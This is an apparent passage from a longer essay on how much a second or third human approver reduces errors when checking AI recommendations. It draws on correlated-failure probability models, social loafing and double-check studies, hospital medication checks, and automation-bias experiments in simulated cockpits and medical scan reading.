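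One case cannot show how often checkers miss wrong payments. Lawsuits make checkers look worse than they are, because when a checker catches a wrong payment, the bank corrects it and no court hears about it. The case is better evidence of what a checker needs to look at. Someone who had never heard of a wash account could have stopped the payment by comparing the $894 million about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million Citibank meant to send.

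## Calculating what a second approver adds

Citibank's three approvals failed because all three people held the same false belief about the software. Three failures on one payment would have been far less likely if their errors had had unrelated causes. The protection an extra approver adds depends on how often approvers fail for a shared reason, and can be calculated with basic probability.

### Approvers who err independently

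Let *p* be the probability that an approver consents to a piece of bad advice. Suppose a firm acts only if all *n* of its approvers consent, and they make mistakes independently. The probability that they all consent to the same bad advice is then *p*ⁿ.

If the bookkeeper and the owner each pass one forged invoice in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one in a hundred will get past both. A third such approver would reduce that to one in a thousand. By this calculation, a firm could make the risk as small as it liked by adding approvers.

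Independence is a demanding condition, though. It means that the owner is no more likely to pass a forged invoice because the bookkeeper passed it. But forgeries vary in quality. If the bookkeeper missed one, it was probably a good forgery, so the owner is more likely than usual to miss it too. This holds even if the two work in separate buildings and never speak.

### Bad advice that convinces everyone

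A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that a share *c* of bad advice convinces everyone who reads it. The forged invoice whose new account number the AI tool missed would belong here, if nothing else in front of the approvers could reveal the change. Each approver passes the remaining bad advice independently, with probability *q*. The probability that all *n* approvers pass a piece of bad advice is then:

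*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

Extra approvers reduce only the second term, so the total never falls below *c*.

Suppose that 5% of bad advice convinces every approver and that each approver passes 10% of the rest. One approver then passes 14.5% of all bad advice, which is the 5% plus a tenth of the other 95%. The table compares the results for larger groups with what a firm would expect if it knew the 14.5% figure and assumed that approvers make mistakes independently.

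| Approvers who must all consent | Actual false approvals | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Two | 5.95% | 2.1% |
| Three | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The second approver is well worth having here because they cut false approvals by more than half. The third lowers the rate by less than one further percentage point. A firm that assumed approvers err independently would underestimate the risk of a false approval nearly threefold with two approvers and about seventeenfold with three.

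The number of approvers also affects which improvements help most. Training might halve *q* by making each person better at spotting ordinary errors, while a new source of information might halve *c* by exposing errors that everyone had missed. With a single approver, halving *q* is better, cutting false approvals to 9.8%, compared with 12.3% from halving *c*. With two approvers, halving *c* is better, giving 3.5% compared with 5.2% from halving *q*, because the second person already catches most of the ordinary errors and those that remain are mainly shared.

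Engineers call the shared part common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. For example, two backup pumps could both fail because of the same design flaw. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) mentions several standard ways to model this, including the beta factor, which is the share of one component's failures that come from a common cause. In the example, 5 of every 14.5 false approvals by one person come from advice that would convince anyone, so the beta factor is about 34%.

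Engineers can also represent a shared dependency directly. If one support system feeds two pumps, they draw its failure as a single fault that disables both. An AI tool whose output both approvers read is a similar dependency, except that approvers can sometimes notice when it is wrong.

### How often two approvers fail together

A firm cannot easily observe *c*, but it can count how often two people make the same mistake. In the example, the owner passes 14.5% of all bad advice. Of the bad advice that the bookkeeper has passed, the owner passes 41%, which is 5.95 divided by 14.5.

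Statisticians usually express this as a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the approvers always err together. Here it is the difference between the 5.95% that both pass and the 2.1% expected under independence, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.31.

Nuclear safety specialists had a similar problem, because an operator who makes one mistake may be more likely to make the next. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Laboratories, NUREG/CR-1278) defines five levels of dependence between tasks. Each level has a formula for the chance that a second task fails once the first has failed, where *k* is the second task's failure rate without any dependence. The handbook applies these formulas both to one person's successive tasks and to tasks that different people perform. The table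 gives the results for two approvers who each pass 14.5% of bad advice.

| Dependence | Formula | Owner passes what the bookkeeper passed | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 57.3% | 8.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 14.5% |

The example's 41% therefore lies between moderate and high dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) writes all five formulas as *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence. It is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. If both approvers have the same error rate, *a* equals the correlation between their errors, which is 0.31 in the example.

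These levels were set by convention rather than measured. Yang and Park say that the handbook gave no basis for the values and recommended updating them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since published a model based on how a first failure changes the context for later actions.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Across eight pairs of actions, their estimates ran from 20% to 100%. Each pair had at most 16 trials, and six of the eight estimates rest on a single trial in which both actions failed. They also assumed that an action with no dependence would fail once in a thousand times. If students often fail a step simply because it is hard, this assumption makes the steps look more dependent than they are. One pair's estimate of 25%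 would drop to about 17% if the true failure rate were one in ten. Yang and Park acknowledge that the study is preliminary, and it does not provide a value that a firm could use for two people reading AI advice.

A firm could run its own test with the same formula. Suppose it mixes 200 bad recommendations into the ordinary work and has the bookkeeper and the owner judge all of them separately. The owner must judge even those the bookkeeper refuses, so that the firm can measure how often she fails overall. If the bookkeeper approves 29 and the owner approves 12 of those 29, the owner's conditional failure rate is 41%. Even with a test of this size, the estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%, which covers nearly the whole range from moderate to high dependence.

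### What makes failures dependent

Whaley and Kelly argue that in tasks larger than pressing a single button, dependence comes from a wrong mental picture that persists. They distinguish slips from mistakes. Someone who slips, by pressing the wrong button despite understanding the situation, is no more likely to fail at the next task, but someone who has misunderstood the situation probably is, until new information corrects the misunderstanding. Changing the crew may help but does not guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share a mindset.

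They illustrate this with an event at a reactor that was shut down. A relief valve opened and stayed open. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, after about 2,000 gallons of coolant had drained away. Analysts considered what would have happened if the operators had failed to recognise the leak. As the level dropped further, the pumps would have started to malfunction and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge that these alarms would have given the same operators new evidence and forced them to think again, so they assign zero dependence between missing the leak and failing to replace the coolant.

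By contrast, the owner who reads the same AI recommendation as the bookkeeper gets no new evidence. SPAR-H, a simplified method derived from the handbook, has a rule for a series of checkers. Analysts must assign at least moderate dependence to the third error in a sequence, and at least high dependence to the fourth, unless there is a compelling reason to assign less. Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, and say dependence is likely when checker and operator know and trust each other and the check does not use a form. Many small firms approve payments in much this way. If the AI's bad advice counts as the first error and the bookkeeper's consent as the second, the owner's consent would be the third and a further approver's the fourth.

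The example shows the same rising dependence. A third approver passes 86% of the bad advice that the first two passed, because most of it belongs to the 5% that convinces everyone.

This figure depends on the assumption that some advice convinces everyone. Persuasiveness may instead vary smoothly, with some bad advice fooling one reader in ten, some half and some nearly all. If it follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for probabilities) with the same 14.5% error rate and 0.31 correlation, two approvers still pass 5.95% of bad advice. But three pass 3.3% instead of 5.1%, and the figure keeps falling slowly as the group grows. A firm therefore cannot learn from a test on two approvers what a third would add. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses a smooth model of this kind and proves that, if everyone must consent,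 any positive correlation raises false approvals above *p*ⁿ.

### The cost in sound advice refused

An added approver can stop good payments as well as bad ones. Suppose each approver wrongly refuses 10% of sound advice, independently of the others. Two approvers will both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of it, so the firm refuses 19%. With three approvers, the firm refuses about 27%.

Bad advice may be rare, so these percentages can represent very different numbers of recommendations. Suppose the AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations to pay and 10 of them are bad. A single approver would follow 1.45 bad recommendations on average and refuse 99 sound ones. Two approvers would follow 0.6 and refuse 188, which is about 104 extra refusals for each bad payment prevented. A third approver would add about 940 refusals for each further bad payment prevented.

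Adding a second approver may still be worthwhile. If a false refusal leads only to a short telephone call that costs the firm 10, and the approver's own time is ignored, a second approver is justified when the average bad payment would lose more than about 1,040. A third is justified only when the loss would exceed about 9,400. If a false refusal means that a patient goes without urgent treatment, the harm prevented would have to be much greater to justify either approver.

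The refusals may also overlap. If the same odd-looking invoices make both approvers suspicious, the owner will refuse few that the bookkeeper has not already refused, and the total could stay close to 10%. When errors are correlated, a second approver therefore stops less bad advice but also blocks less sound advice.

### Must everyone consent, or is one enough?

In some organisations, a proposal goes ahead if anyone with authority accepts it. For example, an inventor turned down by one investor can try another. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) calls this arrangement a polyarchy and compares it with a hierarchy, in which a proposal must pass every level. A two-person rule is a small hierarchy in this sense, even if the two people have equal rank.

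A hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals and also fewer good ones. To see which is better, suppose that two people judge independently and that each accepts a good proposal with probability *g* and a bad one with probability *b*. The hierarchy accepts *g*² of the good proposals, while the polyarchy accepts all except the (1 − *g*)² that both people refuse. The difference is 2*g*(1 − *g*). For bad proposals, it is 2*b*(1 − *b*). The polyarchy is therefore better if:

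(share of good proposals) × (gain from each) × *g*(1 − *g*) > (share of bad proposals) × (loss from each) × *b*(1 − *b*)

If the two people are equally prone to both kinds of error, *g*(1 − *g*) equals *b*(1 − *b*), and whether to require one consent or two depends only on the proposals. One should be enough if accepting every proposal unexamined would do more good than harm, and both should be required if it would do more harm than good. This explains why a two-person rule suits nuclear weapons, where one wrong act could be catastrophic. It suits routine advice less well if most of the advice is sound and errors are easy to correct.

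There are also rules between these extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz examined how large a committee should be and how many members must agree, given that each evaluation costs something. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually not optimal.

The invoice example supports this. The table uses the same 1,000 recommendations and assumes that 5% of bad advice convinces everyone.

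| Rule | Bad advice followed (of 10) | Sound advice refused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 2.3 | 10 |
| One approver | 1.45 | 99 |
| Two of three | 0.8 | 28 |
| Both of two | 0.6 | 188 |
| All three | 0.5 | 268 |

Requiring any two of three approvers lets through slightly more bad advice than requiring both of two, but it blocks 160 fewer sound recommendations. The firm still never acts on one person's word, and the third approver need only look at a case when the other two disagree. The arrangement is weaker against insiders, because a dishonest bookkeeper would need only one accomplice and could choose between two colleagues.

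Majority voting doesn't remove shared errors either. Li and Hai derive a limit for large committees whose members' judgements share a common component. If each member is right 80% of the time and the underlying judgements have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives an error rate of about 14% for the majority, even in a very large committee.

They also tested their approach on committees of AI models, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Setting the number of required approvals according to how serious a wrong approval or a wrong rejection would be, instead of always using a majority, reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from weighing the two errors. These figures don't apply to human approvers,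 because the voters were machines, but a firm could use the same method.

### Effort and unequal skill

So far, each approver's error rate has stayed the same no matter how many others there are. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models people who choose how carefully to check for errors. Each person dislikes effort, and all are punished if an error gets past everyone. As the group grows, each person's effort matters less, so everyone checks less carefully.

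Whether the group as a whole becomes less reliable depends on how the effort needed to halve a person's error rate changes with each successive halving. Cheng states this condition as an elasticity. If each halving takes more effort than the one before, larger groups are safer. If each takes the same effort, ten people are exactly as reliable as one, because they relax just enough to cancel the benefit. If each takes less, adding people makes the group less reliable. The model leaves out pride, professional duty and fear of personal blame, all of which might keep people careful.

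In the invoice example, approvers would have to relax a great deal, each passing about 32% of the ordinary bad advice instead of 10%, before the second one became worthless. Experiments on social loafing give some idea of how far people relax. But carelessness could also raise *c* if both approvers stopped making the one telephone call that would have exposed a convincing forgery.

Approvers may also differ in skill. If the bookkeeper passes ordinary bad advice with probability *q*₁ and the owner with probability *q*₂, the joint false approval rate is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂. Replacing the owner with someone who passes only 2% of ordinary bad advice would reduce that rate from 5.95% to 5.2%, if the same 5% of bad advice still convinces everyone.

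Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, show that the handbook's formulas are consistent with the laws of probability only if both people have the same failure rate. Suppose a careless bookkeeper passes 40% of bad advice and an expert owner passes 4%. Complete dependence would mean that the owner passes everything the bookkeeper passes, which is 40% of all bad advice. Since she passes only 4%, she can pass at most a tenth of what he passes.

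Herberger and Boring also point out that the handbook has no level for negative dependence, where one failure makes another less likely. This might happen when two approvers know different things. Suppose the bookkeeper knows the suppliers well and the owner knows what the firm ordered. A forgery that copies a supplier's style might fool the bookkeeper but list goods that the owner never bought. The chance that both approvers fail could then be lower than *p*ⁿ, even though neither is especially skilled.

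The share that convinces everyone therefore depends on the approvers as well as the AI. A second bookkeeper with the same training might leave it at 5%, while a warehouse manager who knows what arrived could reduce it, even if she were worse at spotting ordinary errors.

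## How people check when someone else is also checking

A bookkeeper who knows that the owner will check every invoice after her may check less carefully, and the owner may do the same because the bookkeeper has already checked. Psychologists call this social loafing. People put less effort into a task because they share responsibility for it, and this can happen in groups as small as two.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study from the Technische Universität Berlin, summarises earlier research showing that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when they expect their partner to do well, and when their own work duplicates the partner's. Routine approvals can easily meet all these conditions. The firm records only that both people consented, nearly every payment is genuine so checking seems unimportant, the bookkeeper is competent, and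 the owner is repeating the bookkeeper's work.

People can also work harder when others are present. They often do simple, well-practised tasks better in front of others, and they may compete if everyone can see who did what. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which effect is stronger when two people check the same thing.

### Two people watching one machine

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment with 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. For about 48 minutes they ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some worked alone, while others were told that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses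 and that only the team's result would count.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a crewmate averaged 85. Pairs covered 125 between them, counting any diagnosis that either person checked. The pairs' lead over people working alone was not statistically significant, though such a small experiment could miss a real benefit. Most of that lead came early, and as the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with crewmates slightly less.

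A participant working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses. Two people who each checked that many, and chose which ones independently, would together have checked about 95%, or 137. The pairs checked 125, so they lost about half of the gain expected from a second person.

This experiment measured how often people checked but not how many errors they caught, because the automation never failed. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both, in two experiments where people again monitored automation while doing other tasks. Some participants worked alone and others with a partner. Among those with a partner, one group learned that only the team's performance would be evaluated, and another expected individual feedback afterwards.

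Participants who expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two of them together did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so two of them together did better than one person.

In the invoice example, a 25% loss would make each approver pass 32.5% of ordinary bad advice instead of 10%, just enough to cancel the benefit of adding a second approver. Loafing would do less damage if the approvers were worse at catching bad advice alone. Someone who catches 60% alone would fall to 45%, but two such people would still catch about 70% between them. By this calculation, a 25% loss cancels the second approver's benefit only if a lone approver would catch more than about 89%.

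According to Cymek and colleagues, Sagan calculated that if each added person reduced individual reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three would still be more reliable than a lone operator, but larger crews would eventually be less reliable.

Nobody knows whether office approvers loaf as much as laboratory participants. An approver who lets a forgery through may lose their job, which should make them more careful. But they also approve payments for years, and the 2016 results suggest that loafing grows with time.

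The effect of individual feedback fits Cheng's model, in which people make less effort because everyone is punished together. A firm could apply this by planting test invoices and telling each approver how many they caught. Recording that both people clicked "approve" would not provide the same feedback, since the record doesn't show who actually checked.

### Checking after someone else

Approvers usually work in sequence, so the owner sees a payment only after the bookkeeper has entered it. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see how well the first was doing. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

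The second person's behaviour is understandable, because if a good bookkeeper misses one bad invoice in 500, the owner could look at hundreds without finding anything. But it means the owner's check gets weaker as the bookkeeper gets more reliable.

One remedy is a blind check, in which the second person doesn't know what the first concluded. The owner would then not keep seeing that the bookkeeper was right about the invoices. But a blind check doesn't prevent loafing. In the 2016 experiment, partitions stopped the crewmates from seeing each other's screens, they were told not to talk, and neither was alerted when the other found an error. They still checked less than people working alone, because they knew that someone else was checking.

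It can also be hard for an observer to tell that a person has stopped checking properly. *Lean back or lean in?* tested 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurred except inside a small window that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record what each person looked at. One group worked alone. The other group received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with the defects marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds but missed five in the last.

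On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and reported a high level of effort, so the second group probably found fewer defects because they looked less attentively. The experiment can't fully separate loafing from trust in a machine or distraction by the red marks. Still, a log showing that the owner opened every invoice and spent a minute on each would not prove that she had checked them.

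### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. In *Independent Double Checks*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices explains that two people must check the work separately, without knowing each other's results. For example, a pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then checks the order, recalculates the dose and compares that result with the syringe.

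When a nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to confirm, the check is not independent because the colleague now expects to see five units. Researchers call this a primed check. The emails at Citibank primed the senior approver in much the same way.

Nurses seldom do independent checks. In 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for most drugs and explained each step. Of the 3,563 doses that needed one, 36 (1%) received it. Another 92.5% received a primed check, in which two nurses were present but did not judge independently, and the other 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

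A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. These rates are high partly because they include departures from hospital policy and the manufacturer's instructions, as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the researchers estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, but the checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to determine whether independent checks would have worked better.

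For lower-risk drugs, such as vitamins and creams, nurses could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. This may be because nurses asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second person is most useful. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But the observers could not randomise who received a check, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in other ways.

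### Do independent checks catch more errors?

Reviews have found little firm evidence on whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found thirteen studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the thirteen measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. An earlier review, *Double checking the administration of medicines*, covered research up to October 2010 and found one randomised trial in a clinical setting, which reported a statistically significant fall in errors.

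ISMP is more optimistic. It cites studies in which a second check caught up to 95% of errors and concludes that independent checks could reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. But the 95% figure comes from work on dispensing drugs and on pharmacy orders, and other studies ISMP lists found much lower rates. In one simulation, nurses who used a general checklist caught only 15% of cases where a drug was meant for a different patient. They caught 80% when the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers, so the second person may need to know exactly what to look at.

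Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, put 43 pairs of nurses through a simulated emergency and assigned each pair to single or double checks. All of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking pairs. Nurses could spot the wrong vial by reading its label, but noticing the wrong dose required a calculation based on the patient's weight.

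A larger simulation, reported in March 2026, tested independent double checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs, and each pair used both single and double checks, in random order. They caught 66.3% of the planted errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks. If two people each caught 66.3% and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 89%. The pairs achieved about half of that theoretical gain, as in the 2016 control-room experiment.

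Only experienced nurses benefited from double checks, catching 82.5% of errors with them and 63.2% with single checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67.0% with double checks and 73.0% with single checks, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Being first therefore reduced their detection by about a fifth, close to the loss in Cymek's 2018 experiments. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

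### Rank, trust and pressure to agree

A second person can also talk the first out of a correct doubt. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some nurses who suspected a problem were wrongly reassured or hurried along by their partner. This could be worse than having no second person, since a nurse working alone might have phoned the pharmacy.

People find it harder to object to a senior colleague's work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. ISMP lists deference to authority, habit and too much trust in the person who did the work among the common reasons checks fail. *Systemic Causes of In-Hospital Intravenous Medication Errors* reports that staff checked less thoroughly when they worked with a colleague they trusted. Its suggested remedies include equal responsibility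 and the power to challenge the prescriber.

The bookkeeper and the owner have the same difficulty. If the owner says she wants a supplier paid today, the bookkeeper could refuse to enter the payment, but she would be refusing her employer, and she may assume the owner has already checked. Recording her own view before hearing the owner's would help, and it would also make it harder for either of them to pretend afterwards that they had agreed all along.

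### What a second checker needs

Holding each checker separately accountable has the best experimental support, from Cymek's 2018 experiments with individual feedback. However, those were laboratory experiments on people monitoring a machine. An employer would also have to use individual scores carefully, because an approver judged only on forgeries caught could protect herself by refusing too many genuine invoices.

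Experiments support blind checks less directly. The 2026 simulation had no group that made primed checks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the checks being blind. Cymek and Manzey's sequential experiment is consistent with the idea that people check less when they see a partner's good results. The other support for blind checks comes from hospital practice and the plausible argument that people tend to see what they expect.

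Blind checking also works better against some errors than others. ISMP distinguishes a person's own errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same slip, but may well misread the same label. Similarly, if both approvers read the same bad advice from an AI tool, it may well mislead them both, even if neither knows what the other decided.

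The case for equal standing comes mainly from interviews, reviews of failed checks and the experience of hospital staff. Early-career nurses did poorly in the 2026 simulation, but their inexperience could explain this just as well as their rank.

Approvers also need time. Zhao and colleagues reviewed fourteen publications and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available all made nurses less likely to follow double-checking rules. This evidence is mostly about whether checks happen, and less about how well people do them. One study that ISMP cites found that workload did not affect how many errors people caught with an independent check. ISMP recommends saving such checks for the most dangerous steps, so that staff have time to do them properly. A firm might therefore require a full second check for changes to a supplier's account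 number but none for small repeat payments.

A checker's power to refuse depends entirely on what happens in practice when they refuse. They have little real power if a colleague can overrule them on the spot or if their manager treats every refusal as obstruction. The Munich bribery experiment suggested that checkers must also be willing to use the power they have.

An approver who meets all these conditions may still check the wrong thing. ISMP wants both people to check whether a drug and dose suit the patient, as well as whether they match the prescription. A nurse, unlike a missile crew, can judge this from information such as the patient's weight, allergies and test results. An owner approving an AI recommendation can do something similar by comparing it with what the firm ordered and received.

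### How outside verifiers stay independent

Software engineers have stricter rules for critical systems. Standard 1012 from the engineering organisation IEEE (2025) sets out how to verify that a system meets its requirements and validate that it does what its users need. When outsiders do this work, engineers expect them to be technically, managerially and financially independent. NASA also treats these three kinds of independence as key.

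The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* explains technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence requires verifiers who did not help develop the software and who form their understanding of the problem without the developers' influence. They should also have their own tools for testing and analysis. Managerial independence means that they report to a separate organisation and choose what to examine, how and when. They should give their findings to the developers and the managers at the same time, so that nobody can quietly suppress them. Financial independence means that the development team can't cut their budget.

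Technical independence is similar to a blind check but stricter, because a verifier who works blind with the developer's tools can still be misled by errors in those tools. Managerial independence protects a verifier's standing and power to object, and financial independence protects the time and money needed to check properly. But none of the three prevents loafing within the verification team. Two verifiers from a fully independent company could each leave the work to the other unless somebody evaluates them separately.

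Few pairs of approvers would meet this standard. The National Academies describe four arrangements, ranging from "classical", which has all three kinds of independence, to "embedded", in which verifiers work beside the developers, report to the same level of management and share their checklists. They say the embedded kind "can only barely be thought of as independent". A bookkeeper and an owner who share an office and a procedure are close to the embedded arrangement.

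More separation between verifiers and developers is not always better. The US Air Force reported that the further verifiers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. It also reported that outside verification caught errors everyone else would have missed, and that the presence of a capable verification team encouraged developers to take more care. This is the opposite of loafing, perhaps because the developers knew that any errors would be traced to them. The report is based on experience, not a controlled comparison.

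The National Academies accept that verifiers must sometimes share a tool with the developers because a separate version would be impractical. In that case, the verifiers should run extra tests on the tool to make sure it does not hide errors from both teams. Two approvers who read the same AI recommendation share a tool in this sense.

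## When all approvers rely on the same AI

If the bookkeeper and the owner read the same AI recommendation, they can make the same mistake when the recommendation is wrong and both give it the same weight. This can happen even if they work in separate rooms and record their decisions before comparing them. It can also happen if the firm scores each of them on planted test invoices, gives them enough time, and lets neither overrule the other.

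Two approvers who rely on the same AI tool can both approve a forged invoice even when each reasons well. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time for both genuine and forged invoices, half of all invoices are forged, and each approver consents if an invoice is more likely genuine than not. The tool calls an invoice genuine, so the odds are 19 to 1 that it is. The bookkeeper notices some odd wording, which is five times as likely in a forgery. That lowers her odds to 19 to 5, or about 79%, and she approves. The owner misses the wording but can't remember ordering the goods, which is also five times as likely if the invoice is forged. Her odds also fall to 19 to 5, and she approves.

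The AI's answer outweighed each approver's doubt separately, so both approved. If they had combined their doubts and counted the AI's answer only once, the odds would have been 19 to 25, and they would have refused. Discussing the invoice would have helped here, and one drawback of keeping checks blind is that it prevents such discussion.

An approver often has no doubts to add because they relied on the recommendation instead of looking for themselves. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation, particularly from a language model, makes people put less effort into thinking of alternatives. In the joint approval formula, advice that has this effect on both approvers adds to the share that convinces everyone.

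In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were wrong about 20% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and about 80% of the time when it was incorrect. If two such radiologists decided independently, both would be wrong on about 4% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and about 64% of those with an incorrect one.

### Two people watching one cockpit display

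The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and it also appeared in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000). Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 two-person crews.

Participants flew a simple simulated aircraft on a computer. The pilot followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, so there were six chances to make each kind of error.

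In the two-person crews, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while multiplying two-digit numbers, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other work.

Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. About half missed at least one event, and nearly 80% followed at least two wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error.

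If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six) and their misses were unrelated, about 10% of the events (0.6 out of six) would be missed by both. An improvement that large would probably have shown up in an experiment of this size, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

The experimenters also compared three kinds of training. They told one group that it could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and a second group that it must. They told a third group that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described both kinds of error and explained how to avoid them. The average number of commission errors was 3.84 in the first group, 3.31 in the second and 2.59 in the third. Only the third group did significantly better than the others.

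Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but it had no significant effect. None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors, perhaps because people have no instruction to verify when the aid is silent. Even the participants who had learned about the bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A firm that adds "please check this recommendation" to its approval screen should therefore expect little benefit.

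The experiment tested shared watching, which is weaker than a two-person rule. The co-pilot could presumably speak up, but the pilot could press the button without the co-pilot's consent. The co-pilot's attention was also partly taken up by multiplication problems. If both had needed to press the button, and each had independently followed 54% of the wrong instructions, they would have acted on about 29% of them. A veto might therefore have helped a good deal, although it is doubtful that their errors would be independent when both were listening to the same aid.

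Skitka reports that the bias persisted in a parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center, which used professional pilots in two-person crews. The study shows that trained crews are not immune, but no pilots flew alone for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot reduced errors. Pilots also don't always follow their own standards of evidence. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false message, although they later said that such a message was insufficient evidence.

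### Do people look and disagree, or fail to look?

The students could have avoided every commission error by reading a gauge. In another study, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. These students learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were, then chose which engine to shut down. Over 18 choices, they showed no general preference for the computer and usually followed whichever source was more reliable.

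This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and then dismissing them. If so, showing approvers the contrary evidence directly should help. But it will not help everyone. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites studies in which some people followed wrong advice even after examining the information that contradicted it.

Many people can keep trusting one system for years despite such evidence. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system, which was not an AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 UK Post Office branch managers. The system's users accepted its errors and preferred to believe that hundreds of them were thieves. Convicting someone normally requires several people to agree, but that is little protection if they all take the same accounts as proof.

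### Doctors who use the same AI

Most studies of AI advice report how often individuals are wrong, but to assess a two-person rule we need to know how often two people are wrong about the same case. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two experiments at a teaching hospital in China, with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans.

In the first experiment, 336 trainees judged whether growths in 30 lung scans were cancerous. Some had help from an AI that marked each growth and estimated the probability of cancer. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly, and the experimenters warned trainees that it could be wrong. AI help with the scans raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5% among those who had trained without AI.

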